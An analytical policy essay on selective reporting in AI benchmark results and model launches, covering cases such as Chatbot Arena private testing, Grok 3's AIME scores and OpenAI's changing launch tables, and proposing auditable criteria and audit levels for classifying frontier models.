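The best evidence supports keeping a dated record and having someone compare it with the final report. The FDA had the original plans and results of the antidepressant trials, and its statisticians reanalysed the raw data before the agency decided whether to approve a drug. A company could not make an unsuccessful trial look successful to the FDA by changing the main outcome, but it could do so in a journal, because editors did not check articles against the FDA's files. The plans therefore did not protect doctors who relied on published research.

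The evidence that registration works without checking is weaker. The COMPare project depended on registration because the team needed an earlier record to compare with each article, but most of the trials still had undeclared discrepancies. The team also could not make journals publish corrections. Endorsing the CONSORT checklist was clearly not enough either, though the project did not examine journals that had never endorsed it, and their articles might be worse.

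The gap between what is plausible and what researchers have shown is largest for enforcement. The journal editors' rule worked quickly because researchers who ignored it risked being refused publication, and drug companies follow the FDA's rules on evidence because they want approval. Nobody has tested whether routine fines would be as effective at getting missing results reported, since the FDA has yet to impose one.

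## Selective reporting in machine learning and model launches

No regulator holds all of an AI company's test results the way the FDA held those for antidepressants, so outsiders can rarely measure how much a developer has left out, though they can study what it publishes. Before a launch, a developer chooses which rival models and versions to include in its results table, which benchmarks to use, how to set up the tests, how many attempts to allow, and which variant of its own model to show.

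### What goes into a launch table

Developers report very different benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A customer comparing two companies' announcements will often find few tests in common.

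Some of this variety is harmless. The releases included image, audio and video models, which need different tests, and Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers may report more. They also couldn't see unpublished scores, so they couldn't tell whether developers had left out bad results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem with two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. Neither has a published score on a widely used set of science questions, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result.

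If developers generally picked flattering benchmarks or trained for them, their models should look stronger on those benchmarks than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this by comparing models' estimated capabilities on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with their estimated capabilities on ten that none had reported. It finds no statistically significant sign of either practice. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against the view that published scores are mostly inflated.

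Developers often copy rivals' scores from other sources. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) had two AI models read a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and a third settle their disagreements. Developers had rerun the competing models under one setup for only eight of the reports, and had copied at least some of the comparison scores for 22. Copying takes little work, and a rival has probably tested its own model with care, but two columns of the same table can then come from tests run under different conditions.

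A developer that reruns its rivals' models may run them badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The apparent gains depended on starting scores well below those others had already reported for the same models. The safest table would give both the rival's published score and the new one, so readers could see any gap.

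Readers also need the test settings, and developers seldom supply them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

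Independent checks are also rare, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all such pairs. When several parties report scores, how often they disagree depends on how one groups the results. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, but in only 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party. They applied the threshold without allowing for chance variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

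The number of attempts can change a score a great deal, as with OpenAI's Cyber Range. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that gave its model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, often only one at each self-improvement task, and 32 at each multiple-choice biology question, where the most common answer counted. Each rule may suit its subject, but the resulting percentages are not comparable across subjects.

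### Weak baselines in research on fluids

Academic researchers also compare their methods with weak baselines, which are easy to beat. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids move, and computers can solve these equations approximately by standard methods. Many researchers have claimed that machine learning solves them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed the 76 articles they could find that claimed to outperform a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline.

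The first rule required articles to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also becomes faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. The second required them to use an efficient standard method for the equation in question. Researchers often broke the first rule by timing a fast, approximate machine-learning method against the slow, precise one that had produced its training data.

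McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method beat machine learning. One method that its inventors had presented as 24 times faster was ten times slower. Another was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of a thousand. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known articles on simpler problems, so the ten don't represent the whole field.

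Unfavourable results were also scarce. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 220 of the 232 abstracts that reported experimental results included only favourable ones. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 articles using a technique widely known to be slower than standard methods. Only seven mentioned relative speed, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 61 did so in the abstract.

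That last comparison overstates the difference, because only articles with a speed comparison could be among the 76. The other group's silence still suggests biased reporting if its authors knew their method was slow, as McGreivy and Hakim assume. They call their findings evidence of biased reporting but don't call them proof. They think most of the researchers meant well, but that journals and employers reward positive results.

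An older form of selective reporting is leaving out how many settings were tried for each model. Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as how quickly it learns, and they usually try several combinations and keep the best. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) compared a simple classifier with a neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences. The simple classifier did better on average when each got up to ten tries, and the neural network did better with more. A researcher who gave a favourite model 50 tries and its rival five could therefore reverse the ranking, and readers would not know unless the paper gave both numbers. *Show Your Work* proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of tries.

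### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by votes. People put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site, where the scores stayed private unless the company released the model.

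Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March of that year. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that their experience there had prompted the study.

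Choosing the best of many scores produces a bias even if the variants are identical. Suppose that a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and that each score equals the true level plus a random error from a normal distribution. Measure the errors in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The probability that all 27 are below x is Φ(x)^27, so the expected value of the largest is

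∫ x d[Φ(x)^27] ≈ 2.0

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a follow-up to the work on tuning budgets, gives this formula for an expected maximum. By this formula, the best of the 27 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the variants' true level. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 variants and 2.25 with 50, so most of the advantage comes from the first few variants.

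An experiment by Singh and colleagues helps estimate this effect in rating points. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. On the usual rating scale, a 22-point lead means voters prefer the model about 53% of the time. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places, since four other models ranked between the two identical submissions, which were only 17 points apart.

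The size of the effect became the main dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. Arena's operators replied that these figures depend on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. They calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new people voted on the released model. They also argued that part of any larger gain would be real, because private tests help a company find its best variant.

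The operators are probably right that the bias is modest and that fresh votes remove it. Their objection to the experiment is weaker. They pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical submissions overlap, so the difference between the scores is just noise. But a company that picks the highest of many scores benefits from noise of that size, knowingly or not.

Both sides may be right about fairness. The operators said their policy had been public since March 2024, any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and they had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. But a policy open to everyone can still mostly benefit the companies that know about it and have many models to submit. The operators promised to state the policy more clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

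In an earlier reply, the operators had stressed that they published a score only for the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the reply on his blog and objected that it missed the main point. He argued that if the other scores remain secret, companies have an incentive to game the system, and the public loses useful information about how well those companies build models. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently.

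The figure of two standard deviations is an illustration. It can't serve as an estimate of Meta's gain because it was calculated without the scores of Meta's 27 variants, which probably differed in quality and may have included models of several sizes.

The stronger complaint about Llama 4 was that Meta did not release the variant it had entered on the leaderboard. Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, TechCrunch had noticed that Meta entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the released one. New votes can't correct for this difference, because they also go to the unreleased version.

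Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. A former senior employee's admission is unusually good evidence of intent, and none of the launches below has comparable evidence.

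### Grok 3 and the missing score

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it reported scores of 93.3 for the model and 90.8 for the smaller Grok 3 mini on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* explains that each model answered every problem 64 times, and its most common answer counted as final. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini 82. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, had scored 86.6, and xAI's chart left out its 64-attempt score.

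A majority vote can raise a model's score a great deal. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and scatters its other answers widely, it scores 0.4 points on average with a single attempt. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, and the model scores the full point. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, it will usually score zero with a majority vote. Nobody can convert between single-attempt and majority-vote scores without running the test, so xAI's chart did not show which model was better under equal conditions.

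An OpenAI employee complained about the comparison. Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had also presented results misleadingly, though Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI had mostly done so when comparing its own models. xAI also had a respectable case without the 64 attempts, since *Grok 3 Scales Up* reported that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini's high setting on the previous year's AIME, on science questions and on a coding benchmark.

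It is unclear from these accounts why xAI left the score out. The 86.6 came from MathArena, an outside testing site, so xAI may not have had a 64-attempt figure for its rival. If so, it could have compared single attempts instead.

xAI later published a more generous table. The blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, in *The table was honest*, examined the launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and found that a competitor had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks. A footnote explained that xAI had used the best self-reported or publicly available result for each rival.

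### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company's unreleased o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. He said that o3 did this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing on each answer, and that every other model scored below 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%.

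The two results don't contradict each other. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, says that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* adds that the released model used less computing power than the announced one, and that Epoch tested it on an updated set of problems. OpenAI did disclose the favourable setting, but most people remembered the 25%, which was the score for a product they could not buy.

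OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was sponsoring their work. *The Benchmark Trap* says that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. There is no evidence that it broke the promise, but the arrangement gave outsiders little reason for confidence.

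### GPT-6 Astra's changing table

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and reposted it later that afternoon with different numbers in the results table. Outsiders can rarely see such a change. Forlini compared archived copies of the post for Fortune.

| Score in OpenAI's post | First copy | Later on 3 September | By the next evening |
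|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, while its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rose from 9.8 points to 19.6 within hours and then fell to 14.6.

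OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the test run, and that the corrected figures were its best estimate of the performance available to users. This reasonably explains small changes, but it is less reassuring about hallucination, since two points of noise is nearly half of a 4.2% rate. It also doesn't explain a drop of nearly ten points for a competitor, particularly as companies usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards.

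Some changes helped Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. On a benchmark of health questions, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1%, and its Opus 5 also gained about two points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said it was not unusual for scores to shift in the last hours before a launch, and wanted companies to state what had changed in the test. Hurried corrections would explain the pattern at least as well as manipulation, and Forlini found no evidence of anyone's motive.

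The post also shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the software and tools through which it works on a task. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark got 99.9% with an especially powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. Astra led other public models even at 63%, but that score would give a reader a very different idea of its general ability than one above 99%.

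Meta and Anthropic released models in the same week as OpenAI. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that the published coding scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind. He did not believe the ranking, because the companies had said so little about their harnesses, prompts and methods that the scores might not be comparable.

### When benchmarks wear out

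Even a fair comparison becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. The table of best scores on Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* page includes 98% on a set of hard mathematics problems, 100% on mock competition papers and 99% on the first version of the ARC puzzles. On such tests, a much stronger model can score only a point or two higher than its predecessor, and a few faulty questions can hide the difference.

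When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Developers will be unable to use Tier 4 to show that their next model is far better at mathematics.

SWE-bench Verified had other faults. According to Epoch's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had based much of its case for GPT-4.1 on this benchmark. Its reasons for dropping the benchmark are good, but a company can also drop one just when a rival takes the lead on it, and readers need the scores from the time of the change to tell which happened.

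Organisations that rank models also have to replace outdated tests, and their rankings change when they do. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in fourth place. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that the model lost that position about a week later, when the index was updated. Moonshot could truthfully have advertised the model as fourth in the index before the update but not after it, even though the model itself had not changed.

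When frontier status is in question, a developer can choose between old and new benchmarks to suit its purpose. It can cite accurate results from a saturated test to argue that a new model barely improves on the last one, or equally accurate results from a recent test to advertise a large improvement.

### Results that disappear between reports

A test that a developer drops from one system card to the next is harder to notice than a bad score. Researchers have not yet counted such omissions systematically. The closest evidence is *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which compares pretraining disclosures across 24 pairs of successive releases and finds that developers began disclosing 28 items and stopped disclosing 38. Total scores can hide these changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models, each scored 17 points, although OLMo 3's developers had disclosed three new items and dropped three others.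 When a developer stops disclosing an item, that doesn't necessarily mean it withdrew an old document or changed what it did.

Developers sometimes give a good reason for retiring a safety test. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard test of harmful requests, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It still included the test in the card, so readers could see the scores.

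OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also explains its choice of comparison model. OpenAI says it mainly compares the new model with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Readers who would prefer another comparison can still see which one was used and why.

Reports of outside tests are less consistent. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside assessors only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. They also cite analyses that found the quality of this reporting has declined. When an assessor appears in one card but not the next, the public usually can't tell whether it finished its contract, lost access or found something awkward.

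### When a model looks less capable than it is

A developer can make a model look impressive in a launch table by choosing weak rivals and generous test settings, then make it look unremarkable in a safety report by choosing stronger rivals and stricter settings. Suppose a new model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the company's last public model completed 45%, and an unreleased one completes 62%. The marketing team can announce a 15-point improvement, while the safety team reports that the model does not exceed the company's existing capabilities. OpenAI's two comparisons for GPT-4.1 followed much the same pattern.

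Testing effort matters at least as much. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles fell by more than a third when it had only the standard harness. A developer that tested a dangerous ability with an equally basic setup could place a model well below a threshold that the model would cross if a skilled attacker used it with better tools.

The right score to report also depends on what readers will use it for. OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 5.5% on the company's version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and later changed it to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might restore the lower score because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. The lower score is better for customers comparing products, but the higher one is more relevant to judging how dangerous the model could be if it were stolen or misused inside the company. A safety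 report that gave only the lower score would understate that risk.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that this kind of understatement is common. According to the review, the companies don't try hard enough to draw out their models' abilities, and share too little for outsiders to tell how large the resulting error is. The review also says the companies seldom explain why their models' results, which often look strong, especially in biology and hacking, should count as evidence of safety.

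The critics can't show that companies hold back on purpose in safety tests. Thorough tests take time and specialist staff, which are scarce before a launch, and a team can underestimate a model because it hasn't found the right prompt. But companies face the same limits when they prepare launch tables, and they have a commercial reason to keep looking for a better score there that a safety team with a reassuring result doesn't have.

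A developer can also release the strongest version of a model without publishing safety results for it. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 post, argues that this happened with GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025 without a system card of its own. The post's best guess is that GPT-5.2 Pro was the top model available for at least some biology tasks with dangerous uses until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two months later, but there were no published tests of the Pro version to check this against.

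## Criteria for frontier status that an outsider could check

California wants definitions that outsiders can verify, but none of the definitions in use fully meets that standard. A better one would have to work in the cases where existing definitions failed, such as GPT-4.1 and Deep Think. Seven criteria would prevent most of those failures or at least make them visible:

1. A model is frontier if it meets any one of several triggers.
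2. The developer registers its comparison models, benchmarks and test settings before it knows the results.
3. The developer lists the variants it tested and the tests it ran.
4. It measures changes from the last fully tested version.
5. A model counts as frontier unless a published, reasoned exemption says otherwise.
6. An independent body can inspect the records and reverse the decision.
7. The definition is open to revision on a fixed schedule.

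Most of these ideas appear separately in published proposals. The combination, and the specific numbers and rules without a named source, are inferences from the earlier failures.

### Four triggers, any one sufficient

Under the first criterion, a model is frontier if any of these is true:

- Its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.
- It scores at least as high as the best model publicly available twelve months earlier, on a dated snapshot of a named index such as Epoch's.
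- It crosses a published threshold for dangerous capability, its developer can't rule out that it does, or it exceeds a risk limit in the developer's own safety framework.
- Its developer claims state-of-the-art performance for it in a broad field such as coding or mathematics.

The idea that meeting any one of several thresholds is enough comes from Brundage and colleagues. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) recommended using compute as a first filter alongside capability tests. The fourth trigger is an inference from the GPT-4.1 case. Under it, a company could still call a model "a leading model for coding", but it would have to treat the model as frontier or explain publicly why it should not.

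Each trigger catches models that another would miss. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI in use, found that the existing compute regimes it compared base duties on training compute but not on the compute used to produce answers. It cites four ways to build a model with frontier abilities below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute for each answer. If one of these methods does produce frontier abilities, they should show up in the model's index score or danger tests.

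The danger trigger is the hardest to write because companies word their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common minimum that any company could exceed with a stricter threshold. For cyberattacks, the harm AI adds is the number of attacks a year times the chance of success times the harm per success, minus the same figure for a world without AI. Suppose that without AI, 1,000 attacks a year succeed 10% of the time and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $100 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million.

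Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a company releases the model, since open weights can spread more harm than a monitored API. But they describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any numerical estimate. For now, the danger trigger would have to rely largely on companies' own thresholds.

A model that qualifies should keep its status until an exemption ends it, whatever its rivals release.

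### Records to make before and during testing

The second criterion is meant to stop developers from picking rivals and benchmarks after seeing the scores. A developer would file a dated entry before testing the final version of a model. The entry would list the models to be compared, the benchmarks, the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the margin that counts as a match.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes something similar for safety tests. Developers would register the harms they are looking for, the lowest failure rate the test should be able to detect, their method for choosing prompts and their decision rule. A small test can miss a rare failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer on average once in every 1,000 tries, a test with 1,000 independent tries will miss it about 37% of the time, and one with 3,000 about 5% of the time.

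A developer can register a rule for choosing rival models before those models exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered such a rule on 25 March 2026. It committed to testing future mid-tier conversational models from four named companies if a particular online service listed them, excluding "mini" and "lite" versions. Six later models qualified. *Frontier Lag* also preregistered its definition of the frontier, and it lists where the final analysis departed from the plan.

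If the comparison involves an unreleased model, the developer could file that part of its entry under seal, and the register could publish it when the model comes out. For GPT-4.1, a sealed entry from before 14 April 2025 would have shown whether OpenAI had already chosen o3 as the comparison or cited it only afterwards.

Companies test their models throughout training, so they usually have a good idea of the results before they file. The entry should include any relevant scores they have already seen. Registration must also let developers change their plans, as long as they declare the changes.

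The third criterion, a full list of variants and tests, would reveal practices like Meta's private testing of 27 variants. It would also show when a company releases a version, such as GPT-5.2 Pro, with no published safety tests. For each test, the list would give the exact version, date, settings and score, or a reason for withholding the score. It could be limited to variants that outsiders used and those that went through a full set of tests, rather than covering every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model during training).

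Existing reporting standards cover part of this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 questions for checking how a model report describes its biological and chemical benchmarks. They ask, for example:

- which exact version the developer tested, and with which safeguards switched on
- how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the result is
- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability
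- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Its checklist doesn't cover tests that the developer ran but didn't report, so that part of the third criterion is an inference. But outsiders can apply STREAM without a company's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three reports that developers had published before the standard existed. If details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

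*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to a full list, because it suggests that journal reviewers should ask how many configurations researchers tried. Newer tools could make such lists easier to compare. Reuel and colleagues cite a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency and PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI tests.

The fourth criterion measures change from the last version that received a full test, so a series of small updates can't add up unnoticed. Google's April 2026 framework already uses that baseline, and METR's template adds regular retesting. Two additions are inferred, a numerical limit for each dangerous ability and a rule that a company can't use continued trust in its old reasoning as grounds for skipping the new test.

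The comparison has to include changes to the whole product. Brundage and colleagues call it "configuration drift" when a company changes tools, filters or the routing between models and an earlier audit no longer describes what people are using. This can happen without any retraining. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give companies four business days to file disclosures of material changes.

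### Exemptions, reversals and revisions

The fifth criterion would treat a company's new releases as frontier by default if the company has had a frontier model in the previous two years. Other companies' models would count as frontier only if they met a trigger. When a trigger depends on a fact that only the developer knows, the developer would have to show that its model does not meet it.

Weil and colleagues list five ways in which exemptions can differ: the evidence they require, who decides, how long they last, how rigid the criteria are and how fast the process is. A sensible exemption here would require evidence and last a year. It would take effect when the developer publishes it, unless the danger trigger applies and the developer needs approval first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant exemptions quickly.

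When it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have published a page or two arguing that a stronger model, o3, was undergoing full testing and that GPT-4.1 had no dangerous ability that o3 lacked, with scores to support both points. Readers might have disagreed, but they could have examined the argument.

The sixth criterion assigns fact-finding and the decision to different bodies. An auditor would inspect the developer's records, a public agency would accept or reverse the classification, and the developer could appeal to a court. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar division for Executive Order 14409. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models, and government agencies would make the final decision. These centres already work with the relevant agencies and don't depend on AI developers for money.

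Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, the law requires annual audits of companies above the compute and revenue thresholds that California and New York also use (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

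The law's main weakness is that audits start only after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, and the company makes that judgement first. The auditor can't reverse the company's classification, but can notice during an audit that a particular model should have had a public report, because publishing one is among the duties under review.

The seventh criterion is regular revision, because compute thresholds stop matching capability and benchmarks become less informative over time. Weil and colleagues recommend reviews at predictable times, a competent agency with enough data and staff, and a statement of purpose that limits how far the agency can extend the law. Because models are improving so quickly, a review every six months would be reasonable. The agency should publish each change a few months before it takes effect and apply it only to later releases, so companies can plan.

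### What an auditor would need to see

The public could check some of these criteria from a launch post and a register, but others require access to a company's logs and staff. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
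| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; test logs, records of compute use and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
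| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

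Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not match levels to decisions about frontier status, so the last column below is an inference from what each level can detect.

| Criterion | Record to inspect | What counts as a breach | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
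| 1. Triggers | Launch claims, index scores, danger tests and compute logs | Treating a model as ordinary when it meets a trigger and has no exemption | None for claims; AAL-1 for scores; AAL-2 for declared compute; AAL-3 for hidden training |
| 2. Registration | The dated entry and the logs of the first test runs | Filing after the results; dropping or changing a comparison without saying so | AAL-2 |
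| 3. Full list | The list, test logs and version records | Leaving out a test or a released version that belongs on the list | AAL-2 for a sample; AAL-3 for completeness |
| 4. Cumulative change | Results of the same short tests for every release | Exceeding the limit without a new full test | AAL-1 to repeat the tests; AAL-2 to confirm that customers get the tested version |
| 5. Exemption | The published notice and its evidence | Having no notice, an expired one or one based on false facts | AAL-1 for scores; AAL-2 for internal comparisons |
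| 6. Independent body | Requests for records, refusals and the auditor's contract | Withholding relevant records; ignoring a reversal; hiring an auditor with a financial interest | AAL-2 |
| 7. Revision | The agency's review, its data and the dated definition | The agency missing its deadline or changing the rules retroactively | None |

Most of the checks that depend on a company's internal records need an AAL-2 audit, in which auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample are representative. They could probably find a benchmark result that a hurried team left out, but might miss a training run that executives deliberately hid.

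Compute is especially hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed had an independent technical way to verify a developer's reported compute or confirm that the developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. An auditor can compare the reported total with internal logs and bills, but this is weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

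### What audit pilots have shown

Brundage has a direct stake in auditing. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. In August, AVERI took part in a pilot that addressed one of the main practical obstacles to such audits.

An outside evaluator usually has to show the company its test questions, which could leak into training, or ask for the model's weights, which the company wants to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both. Google put a model and the evaluator's encrypted questions into a secure computing environment, where Google couldn't read the questions and the evaluator couldn't see the weights.

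According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides could approve the code before anything confidential entered the environment. AVERI used unreleased questions from a standard safety test, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the results. In a second run, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions.

The pilot is a real advance on the similar trials that Brundage and colleagues could cite a few months earlier, which involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. But it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from the previous year, and ran on Google's own cloud, so a very suspicious outsider would still have to trust the hardware. A test of one model also could not show what other variants Google had tested. The method would help an auditor check the first and fourth criteria but would help little with the third.

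In a different kind of pilot, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and then commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An auditor could do the same for exemptions and sealed entries when a company keeps part of its reasoning secret.

### Four models under the criteria

The table applies the criteria to three earlier cases and to a hypothetical open-weight model six months behind the leaders. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on unpublished facts.

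| Check | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Deep Think update, February 2026 | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Open-weight model, six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Probably* | Unknown* | Unknown* | Unknown unless the developer says how much data it used* |
| Within a year of the leader | Probably | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| Danger trigger | Unknown* | No, by Google's later tests | Yes, by xAI's own limit on lying | Unknown before release* |
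| Claim of leading performance | Yes | Yes | No clear claim for this model | Depends on the launch |
| Change since the last full test | Unclear* | Large | New model, so it needs a full test | New model, so it needs a full test |
| Published exemption at launch | No | No | No | None assumed |
| Result | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |

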